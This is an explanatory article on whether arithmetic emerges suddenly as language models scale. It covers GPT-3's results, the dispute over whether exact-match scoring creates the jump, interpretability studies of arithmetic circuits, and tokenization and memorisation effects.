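# Emergent arithmetic in large language models: the jump with scale and the search for an internal arithmetic component

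## The claim, and what is needed to test it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody programs it to do arithmetic, but larger models can learn to. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and arithmetic is among their first examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then accuracy rose steeply.

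Some readers saw more in this rise than a better score. Their reading has three parts:

1. Accuracy makes a sharp transition, from near zero to high, over a small range of model size.
2. The transition takes the model from bounded arithmetic (correct answers only up to some size of number, with accuracy falling beyond it) to unbounded arithmetic (correct answers at any length of number, as from someone who applies the rule without slips).
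3. An arithmetic component explains the difference: a part of the network that does the calculating, and that formed during training.

The claim has no canonical author. An early statement of the idea of an internal arithmetic component, though not an endorsement, appears in the blog post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). Nostalgebraist assumed for the sake of argument that GPT-3 had not just memorised a table of sums, and suggested that it might have either a "real internal model of arithmetic" or a general capacity for abstract tasks, including arithmetic. Nostalgebraist left the choice open and allowed for some of each.

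### Why the parts are separable

Evidence for one part of the claim does little to support the others. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that exact-match accuracy, which gives credit only when every digit is right, can make steady gains look sudden. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that Stanford researchers found a gradual rise in addition performance once they gave partial credit for each digit. If they are right, the sharp transition is at least partly a product of the scoring. The network could still contain an arithmetic component that improved gradually.

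A network can also make a sharp transition without learning unbounded arithmetic. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 10.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; GPT-3 has 175 billion) on additions of up to three digits, with the digits of the answer in reverse order. It went from failing at addition to doing it perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. The size of the network stayed fixed, so scale cannot have caused the transition. The networks in the study struggled with numbers longer than those in their training data. Lee and colleagues describe what the networks had learned as a mapping tied to the trained lengths, more than memorisation but less than a flexible algorithm. Something similar may hold for GPT-3, where the limit seems to have risen with scale rather than disappeared.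 Wei and colleagues list three-digit sums as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion.

Having an arithmetic component does not imply being able to handle numbers of any length. A pocket calculator has a circuit for addition, but it can handle only eight or ten digits. A general-purpose reasoner, on the other hand, could add numbers of any length by following the method taught in school, without a dedicated arithmetic component.

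Unbounded arithmetic is also a hard standard to apply, because nobody can test every length and even people who know the rule make mistakes. If someone gets each column of a sum right with probability p, independently of the others, they get an n-column sum right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is about 90% for ten columns and 37% for a hundred. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't by itself prove that the rule is missing. A collapse right where the training examples stop is much stronger evidence, because someone who follows the rule has no reason to suddenly make more mistakes at that length.

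### Column addition, and the size of a table

The rule in question is the one that children learn at school. To add 128 and 367, write one number under the other and start at the right. 8 + 7 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is 9, so write 9 and carry nothing. Then 1 + 3 is 4, and the answer is 495. In symbols, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, counted from the right, and cᵢ the carry into that column, with c₁ = 0. Then

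sᵢ = the last digit of (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Each step of column addition needs only two digits and a carry, so the same step handles numbers of any length. But this works only from right to left, and language models write from left to right. Lee and colleagues point out that a procedure that produces the leading digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start. For instance, 499 + 500 is 999 but 499 + 501 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off a little above 85% when models wrote the answer in the usual order, even with 10,000 training examples, but reached almost 100% when they wrote it in reverse.

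The alternative to adding by a rule is storing a table of sums. There are 9 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ numbers with exactly n digits, so a table covering every ordered pair of them would have (9 × 10ⁿ⁻¹)² entries.

| Digits in each number | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 810 billion |
| 10 | about 8 × 10¹⁹ |

(Since a + b = b + a, an economical table would need only about half of these, which makes no difference to the argument.)

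Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, report that training texts usually contain between 5 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. That much text could easily include most two-digit sums, and perhaps a good share of the three-digit ones. The number of six-digit pairs is more than half the number of tokens in the largest of these texts, and each written sum takes up several tokens, so the text could not contain them all. At ten digits there are about fifty million pairs for each token, and there would still be about half a million if the text were a hundred times larger.

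The count rules out only a table of whole sums. Column addition also uses a table, with 200 entries covering each pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that had memorised those entries and learned to pass the carry along would be both recalling and calculating, so asking whether it memorised or calculated doesn't always have a clear answer. For two- and three-digit sums, which make up much of the evidence for the jump, the count doesn't rule out even a table of whole sums.

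### Inside a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text split into tokens. A token may hold one or several digits of a number. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, every number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. So in "226 − 68 =", the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the model receives 226 and 68 as one token each rather than as columns of digits. The prompt is four tokens long, and the answer, 158, is one more.

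The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so each forward pass yields one token. If the leading digit of an answer comes first, the model has to compute everything that digit depends on, including carries, within one forward pass.

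Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds results back through two kinds of unit, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. Without attention heads, the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear, would have no information about the 226. An MLP neuron belongs to the part of a layer that transforms the vector at a single position. It responds to the residual stream there and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response.

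### How researchers look for a mechanism

In probing, researchers train a small separate classifier to read some quantity off the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the answers to sums in Llama3-8B, with one probe for each layer and token position. The probes could read off the right answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. This is good evidence about when the answer becomes available, but no evidence that the model uses what the probe found. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. For example, the closely related Llama-3.1-8B stores the months of the year in a circle, which probes easily find at the token for the month. Yet in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found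 that the model works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by going round the circle.

Activation patching tests whether an internal value affects a model's answer by changing that value during the calculation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three forward passes: one on the original prompt, say "226 − 68 =", one on a different prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and one in which researchers replace a single internal value in one run with the corresponding value from the other. If the output of the original run moves from 158 towards 38, the replaced value matters to the answer. Putting the foreign value into the original run tests whether the original value was necessary, while putting the original value into the foreign run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the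 original answer. Patching gives causal evidence, which probing cannot, but it depends on assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three: that the chosen parts account for all the causal pathways, that the swap does not activate a parallel circuit that would otherwise be inactive, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest.

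Ablation switches off part of a model to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers may set the part's output to zero, or replace it with the part's average output over many prompts or its output on a random prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this choice can change the result for the same model and task. If the model fails at sums after an ablation, it needed that part for sums, but it may have needed it for everything else too. The part may still have been at work even when nothing fails, because networks often contain backups that take over. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that some parts push the model away from the right answer, and a search for parts that raise the score will miss them.

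The last method starts from a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that suffices for a given behaviour, and measures its faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with its average value and calculated

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL is the score the network gives the right answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. The circuit is c, the whole model is M, and ∅ is the model with every part's output replaced by its average. An F of 1 means the circuit does as well as M, and an F of 0 means it does no better than ∅. The arithmetic circuit's F averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

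That high figure comes from an easy test of 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model already answered correctly, with no operand or result above 1,000. An average can also hide failures on individual inputs. A faithful circuit may not be the only one, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Faithfulness figures also depend on which connections researchers keep active during scoring. In the same study, keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen parts, instead of only the selected connections, inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

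### Three explanations of a correct answer

A model might answer by recalling examples from its training text, such as "12 + 7 = 19". If so, its accuracy should rise with how often a sum or its operands appear in that text, and fall as numbers get longer, because there are too many possible sums of long numbers for the text to include most of them.

A model might have learned an algorithm, a procedure that works for any operands, though not necessarily the one taught in school. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) covers 44 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The models trained only on addition converged on a shared algorithm that was almost always right. For ordinary language models, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a "Clock" algorithm, which adds numbers much as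 one would add rotations of a clock hand.

A model might instead rely on a collection of heuristics, with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. No such neuron can determine the answer alone, but enough of them together can single out the right one. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied do arithmetic this way, rather than by a robust algorithm or memorisation. If a set of heuristics works for numbers up to 1,000, there is no particular reason to expect it to work for larger ones.

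The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm is not always clear. For example, a neuron that fires for every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic, but ten such neurons, one for each last digit, together compute the last digit of any sum in their range exactly.

### When a mechanism counts as a component

Even a network with a perfect algorithm for arithmetic might have no arithmetic component, if the calculation is spread across the whole network or uses the same parts as everything else the network does. Something should pass four tests before it is called a component.

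- Location: the calculation sits in an identifiable place, a set of heads and neurons that a researcher could list.
- Necessity: sums fail without it.
- Reuse: the same part does the work across wordings and tasks. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that serve ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. When they patched the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model often answered "February".
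- Specificity: the part is not simply the machinery for everything else. This is the worry behind nostalgebraist's second possibility, and the same post suggests a way to check it, with "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign has some non-standard meaning. A general reasoner should pick up the new meaning from examples in the prompt. A part that can only do real addition should not.

A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. An early layer that prepares every text for the later ones would pass on location and necessity but fail on specificity. A part might pass every test except necessity if other parts can take over its work. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer suffice for correct answers, which supports location, but roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only to that operation, so reuse is only partial. None of the four tests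 covers the length of the numbers. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found work on operands of at most 100, and a part could pass all four tests in that range and still fail on longer numbers.

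## The jump in accuracy as models grow

The best-known evidence for a jump comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 has long been obsolete, but most of the later argument is about its scores.

OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text each. It then tested them on ten kinds of arithmetic problem: addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four and five digits, multiplication of numbers with up to two digits, and short expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8). Each kind had 2,000 random problems, worded as questions ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and only exactly right answers counted. In the main version of the test, each prompt also contained 50 solved problems of the same kind. This method, called few-shot prompting, shows the model what sort of answer to give but doesn't change its parameters.

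With few-shot prompting, the 175-billion-parameter model got 100% of the two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, 25.5% of the four-digit ones and 9.3% of the five-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything else. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

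Even at 175 billion parameters, this is bounded arithmetic. The fall with length is also too steep for occasional slips to explain. Someone who gets 80.2% of three-digit answers right, with the same chance of a slip on every digit, gets each digit right about 93% of the time. They should then get about 75% of four-digit answers and 69% of five-digit answers, far more than GPT-3 did. (Some sums have one digit more than the numbers in them, but allowing for this barely changes the figures.)

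It is harder to tell how sudden the rise was. Each of the seven smaller models is at most three times the size of the one before it, but the largest is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest. Accuracy could have climbed steadily across that gap or leapt somewhere inside it, and the scores would look the same. The place of the rise also depends on the prompt, as OpenAI's results for two-digit addition show:

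| Parameters | No solved problems | One | Fifty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

Accuracy rises most between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters when the prompt includes one solved problem, and between 13 and 175 billion when it includes none. So part of what improves with size may be the ability to infer the task from the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends comparing prompts with and without examples before claiming that an ability has emerged, and treating prompt style as part of what the test measures.

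### Arithmetic as an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues use arithmetic as an example of an emergent ability, which they argue nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. The arithmetic test in their leading example comes from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and each prompt included two solved problems.

The claimed jump in accuracy was surprising because the general performance of language models is very predictable. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. GPT-3's loss fell smoothly as training computation grew, close to a power law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The average loss over all text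 can fall smoothly even if performance on something as narrow as three-digit addition changes suddenly.

The size at which arithmetic appears varies between models. On the BIG-bench test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues say that better training data might lower the threshold. Using specialised training, Lee and colleagues taught three-digit addition to a network with 10.6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of 13 billion. So the threshold in GPT-3 can't be the smallest size at which a network can hold a method of adding. It more likely reflects how slowly a model learns addition when sums are a tiny part of its training data.

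### Does the scoring create the jump?

The main objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that the models improved smoothly, and that the choice of score made the improvement look sudden. Their argument starts from a loss per token that falls as a power law of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

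The exact form doesn't matter, as long as the loss falls smoothly. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p of the right token,

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. If errors on different tokens are independent, exact-match accuracy on answers of L tokens is about p^L, just as for the columns of a sum. If each digit is one token, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact match, 4 digits | Exact match, 8 digits | Average wrong digits out of 4 |
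| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 0.04 |

Under exact match, a model that gets half its digits right appears incompetent at four-digit answers, while one that gets 95% right appears competent. Exact-match accuracy rises later and more steeply for longer answers. The last column gives a simple version of token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. This distance is about L(1 − p), where L is the answer's length and p is the per-digit accuracy, so it falls linearly as p rises.

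Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the jump depends on how answers are scored. They gave four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication problems to the four GPT-3 models they could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Performance jumped with size when they scored the answers by exact match, but improved steadily when they scored the same answers by token edit distance.

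They also suspected that some small models scored zero only because the test had too few problems. On a test with 2,000 problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.05%. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.2, its exact-match accuracy is 0.03%, and it will quite often score zero. When the researchers generated more problems, every model did better than chance, even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, in line with p^L.

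Their last piece of evidence covers BIG-bench as a whole. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two scores, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. LaMDA had seemed to jump on some tasks under the multiple-choice score, but the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

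Exact match exaggerates GPT-3's improvement at addition, but the improvement is still large. Small models did have some ability that exact match hid. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this on six BIG-bench tasks with sudden jumps, where the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But the objection relies on four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the top two, and these are too few to establish whether the curve is smooth or has a step. The formula also leaves a large rise in per-digit accuracy unexplained. For three-digit addition, assuming three-digit answers, 8% accuracy at 13 billion parameters implies a 43% chance of getting each digit right, and 80% accuracy at 175 billion implies a 93% chance.

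The assumption of independence is wrong as well. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the approximation still matches the reported curves. In addition problems, though, the digits depend on each other through carries, which affects how partial credit should be interpreted. On random four-digit numbers, a model that adds every column correctly but never carries would get the last digit right every time and each of the three digits before it right about half the time, or about 64% of those four digits. It would get the whole sum right only when no column reaches 10, which happens about 9% of the time (0.55⁴). If the model then learned to carry, its digit accuracy would rise from 64% to 100%, a moderate improvement, while its exact-match accuracy would rise from 9% to 100%. Exact match reflects the change better in this case, because the model has just learned half of the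 rule.

Partial credit for correct digits is not the same as partial knowledge of how to add, so a smooth rise in one doesn't imply a smooth rise in the other. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the Stanford result did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Jumps in continuous measures

Several studies have found jumps that remain even when researchers use a continuous measure, such as loss or the probability of the right answer. This suggests that the way answers are scored is not the whole explanation.

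Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, suggest that researchers should plot ability against a model's loss instead of its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, saved copies during training, and compared each copy's loss on that text with its scores on 12 tests. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

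On this account, a model must reach a low enough loss to acquire an ability, and a smaller model can sometimes do so with more training. The figure of 2.2 holds only for this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also checked two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Both showed the same threshold, although the Brier score had already improved somewhat before it, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of the score.

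This is only indirect evidence about sums, because none of the 12 tests was plain addition and the word problems also require reading and several steps of reasoning. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned numerical addition while it still fits the rest of its training text badly. Scores also rose gradually past the threshold rather than jumping.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add binary numbers, mostly 16 bits long, with one token per bit and the lowest bit first. For each computation budget, they tried many combinations of model size and training settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen sums. As the budget grew, the loss hardly changed over a wide range, then fell abruptly to almost zero. The same thing happened when they fixed the model size and added data, and within single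 training runs. Loss is not an all-or-nothing score. The networks also saw each training sum at most once, so they could not have succeeded by memorising the test sums.

The change was less abrupt inside the networks. During the flat stretch, probes could already read some of the carries from the residual stream, mainly those for the lower bits. Naidu and colleagues removed this information from the finished network to check that the network used it. The loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They use the term "quiet features" for useful things a network has learned that don't yet improve its answers.

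This is good evidence that networks can learn addition suddenly, as judged by a measure to which the scoring objection doesn't apply. But these were small networks trained only on addition. In the training data of a model trained on general text, examples of addition are mixed with everything else, and nobody knows whether the drop would be as abrupt.

Averages can also conceal sudden learning. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) followed a small model as it learned addition and grouped the answer digits by how their loss changed during training. The groups clearly showed the skills of adding at particular digit positions, but carrying became visible only after the researchers broke the loss down by separate directions of change in the model's parameters. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that every skill it averages over developed smoothly.

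### Luck

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with very different abilities even if they differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers in reverse and had extra markers to help them match up the columns. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

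As networks grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score rose more evenly because the main change was in the share of networks in the successful group. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see either a steady curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these losses over all the test sums. The networks still fell into two groups on this continuous measure.

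They did find a minimum size. No network could handle the longer numbers until it had at least three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. But the first successes appeared well before most networks of a given size succeeded. The size at which a typical network jumps is therefore a poor guide to the size that the task requires. (Managing 40 digits after training on 35 is length generalisation, but it is a long way from unbounded arithmetic.)

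OpenAI's curve has only one model at each size, so the published results don't show whether a second model with 13 billion parameters would have scored much better or worse than the first.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of luck in ordinary language models, along with a possible cause. They trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using Pythia, a family of public models with many saved copies from each training run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

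Baherwani and colleagues then took the copy from just before the jump and gave some of its attention heads the attention patterns they would have just after it. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In this case, the researchers could trace the jump to a change inside the model, where some heads had learned which earlier tokens to attend to. None of the tasks was arithmetic. Addition needs something similar, since a model has to bring together the right digits from two numbers, but the idea that learning to do this caused GPT-3's jump is a guess.

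Barez and colleagues surveyed this debate in November 2026 and concluded that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanism.

### How GPT-3 reads numbers

A different explanation is the way numbers are split into tokens. GPT-3's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common strings of characters a token of their own. These include some numbers, so numbers of the same length can be split differently. In the post *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist ran every number from 0 to 9999 through the tokeniser of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which works in the same way. Every one- or two-digit number is a single token. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are single tokens and the rest are two, but not always split in the same place. For example, 485 becomes 48 and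 5, while 495 becomes 4 and 95. Among round numbers, 2500 is one token, 3500 is 35 and 00, and 4500 is 4 and 500.

Before a model can use column addition, it has to learn separately which digits each token stands for. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that this is the real difficulty. On this view, a model makes little progress until it has learned the digits for enough tokens, and after that the arithmetic is easy. Gwern predicted that if models received numbers digit by digit, their learning curves would be much smoother, and much smaller models would match the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

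The prediction about size has held up well, at least for models trained specially on arithmetic. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes how GPT-2 was trained further on arithmetic. With numbers in their usual form, GPT-2 reached 53% on two-digit addition and did badly on everything else. When the researchers split each number into units, tens and so on, it learned to calculate with pairs of numbers that were not in its training set. GPT-3 did not seem to benefit when it saw numbers split this way only in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the long prompts hurt its performance, and that the unfamiliar format kept it from using sums it had seen in training. These experiments don't quite test Gwern's prediction, which was about models that read digits from the start.

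The prediction of smoother curves has less support. Naidu and colleagues gave every bit its own token, so their networks didn't have to learn which bits each token represented, but the loss still stayed flat and then dropped.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects its accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, whereas people group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) made the models group digits from the right by adding commas. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

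The commas helped because they changed how the digits were grouped. Other separators in the same places worked about as well, while separators that kept the left-to-right grouping did not help. Grouping from the left can misalign the digits of the answer with those of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both of those numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas fell to about 8%. In those cases it always got the first three digits right, and when it made a mistake in an answer of the right length, the fourth digit was always wrong. This regular pattern suggests that the errors came from the grouping rather than from a general weakness at long sums.

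The accuracy gap between the two ways of grouping digits into tokens was about 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4, which Singh and Strouse presume is the larger model. Larger models seem to handle awkward tokens better. Some of the improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic may therefore have come from reading numbers better, but nobody has retrained the GPT-3 family with one token per digit to find out how much.

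GPT-3's tokenization is also evidence against the scoring objection. The answer to a two-digit addition is never more than 198, and according to nostalgebraist the first number that takes two tokens is 362, so every answer in that test was a single token. With L = 1, p^L is just p, and errors can't compound across tokens. Yet accuracy with one solved problem in the prompt rose from 19.6% at 6.7 billion parameters to 73.0% at 13 billion.

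Exact match can also create a jump because it has a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a score with a threshold can leap from 0 to 1 while the quantity beneath it rises gradually. A model that always gives its most probable answer gets a sum wrong until the right answer becomes the most probable, even if that answer's probability has been rising steadily. But OpenAI's figures are averages over 2,000 sums, and the average would rise gradually if different sums crossed the threshold at different model sizes. The figures suggest that a large share of the sums crossed it within one doubling of model size.

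### What is left of the jump

That doubling is probably the best evidence of a sharp transition in GPT-3. It doesn't depend on errors multiplying across tokens or on the thirteen-fold gap in size between the two largest models, but it does depend on a single training run at each size and on the form of the prompt. Without a solved problem in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 15.4%. The more famous rise in three-digit addition, from 8% to 80%, is a real and large difference between two models, but it can't be called sharp because there is no model between them in size.

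The experiments on small networks make a sharp transition more believable, because addition can appear suddenly in them even when measured by the loss. They do not support the idea that addition appears at a particular large number of parameters. More data or longer training can cause the transition in a network of fixed size, and whether it happens at all can depend on the random seed. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), some numerical skills improve modestly with scale, while others often stop improving unless developers change the model's design or training data.

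OpenAI's scores don't show whether the larger GPT-3 models added in a different way from the smaller ones. A model that had memorised more sums and a model that had learned to carry would both score higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls an ability "mechanistically emergent" only if the mechanism in large models is different in kind from the one in small models, so the scores can't show whether GPT-3's addition meets that definition.

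## How far memorised examples explain the answers

If most of the test problems had appeared in GPT-3's training data, it could have answered them from memory. OpenAI checked for this by searching the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17 (0.8%). It found 2 of the 2,000 three-digit subtractions (0.1%). OpenAI concluded that GPT-3 could have memorised only a trivial fraction of its correct answers.

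OpenAI also found that when GPT-3 answered wrongly, it had often failed to carry a 1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than looking up a memorised answer.

Readers soon disputed both arguments. A text can contain a sum that isn't written as arithmetic. OpenAI's search would have missed, for example, a diet plan that lists a breakfast of 350 calories, 200 from one food and 150 from another. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 was more likely to have "subtle forms of text recognition/memorization" that OpenAI's method couldn't detect than a strong general ability to reason.

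GPT-3 got 80.2% of the three-digit additions right, or about 1,600. If it recalled them all as whole sums, OpenAI's search of the training data missed about 99 out of every 100. The subtractions are even harder to explain this way, because GPT-3 got more of them right (94.2%) although OpenAI found fewer of them in the data.

The objection about carrying is stronger. A model that had memorised only the sums of single digits, and applied them column by column, would also drop carries. Dropped carries are therefore evidence against memorisation of whole sums, but not of single-digit sums. Still, GPT-3 can't have dropped every carry, because only about 17% of random three-digit additions (0.55³) involve no carry, and it scored far higher than that.

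OpenAI did not report whether GPT-3 ever carried a 1 when it shouldn't. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in seven newer systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, using additions of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Carrying errors clustered at the borderline, where a system carried a 1 from a column that came to 9 or failed to carry from one that came to 10. A model that could add single digits but not carry would fail to carry as often from a column that came to 17 as from one that came to 10, and would never carry from one that came to 9. These systems are far more capable than GPT-3, so its errors may have been different.

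### Accuracy and familiar numbers

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's search because the training data was not public. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) instead studied three smaller models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published both the models and their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the text rather than searching for whole sums.

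The largest of the three models was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Its test had 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications. The first number in each problem was a common one below 100, and the second was between 1 and 50. The researchers ranked the problems by how often their numbers occur in the Pile, then subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth from the accuracy on the most common tenth. They did this for three different counts: the first number alone, the two operands within five words of each other, and the first number within five words of the right answer. With two solved problems in the prompt, the results were:

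| | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both operands | Gap by first number and answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |

The 77.6-point gap for multiplication means that GPT-J got at most 22.4% right on the rarest tenth of first numbers. Even these numbers occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times. Multiplying by 24 is no easier in principle than multiplying by 23, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

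This is the best evidence that the models' arithmetic depends on their training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues point out that it also weakens OpenAI's argument, because a search for complete sums can't detect an effect that shows up in counts of individual numbers. They recommend checking for such effects before claiming that a model can reason.

But a frequency effect doesn't show that the model recalled the answers. Recall is one possible explanation, since common numbers appear in more written sums. Another is that common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes the problems easier whatever the method. A third is that the model has a general method but represents rarer numbers poorly, because their tokens appeared less often in training. The researchers say they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder.

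In a variant of the test, the researchers replaced the word "plus" with the symbol #, so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from solved problems in the prompt. Even with 16 solved problems, it got only 26.2% of the additions right, against 88.6% with the usual wording, which suggests that its ability to add depended largely on familiar phrasing. The variant is close to the test with made-up arithmetics that nostalgebraist proposed.

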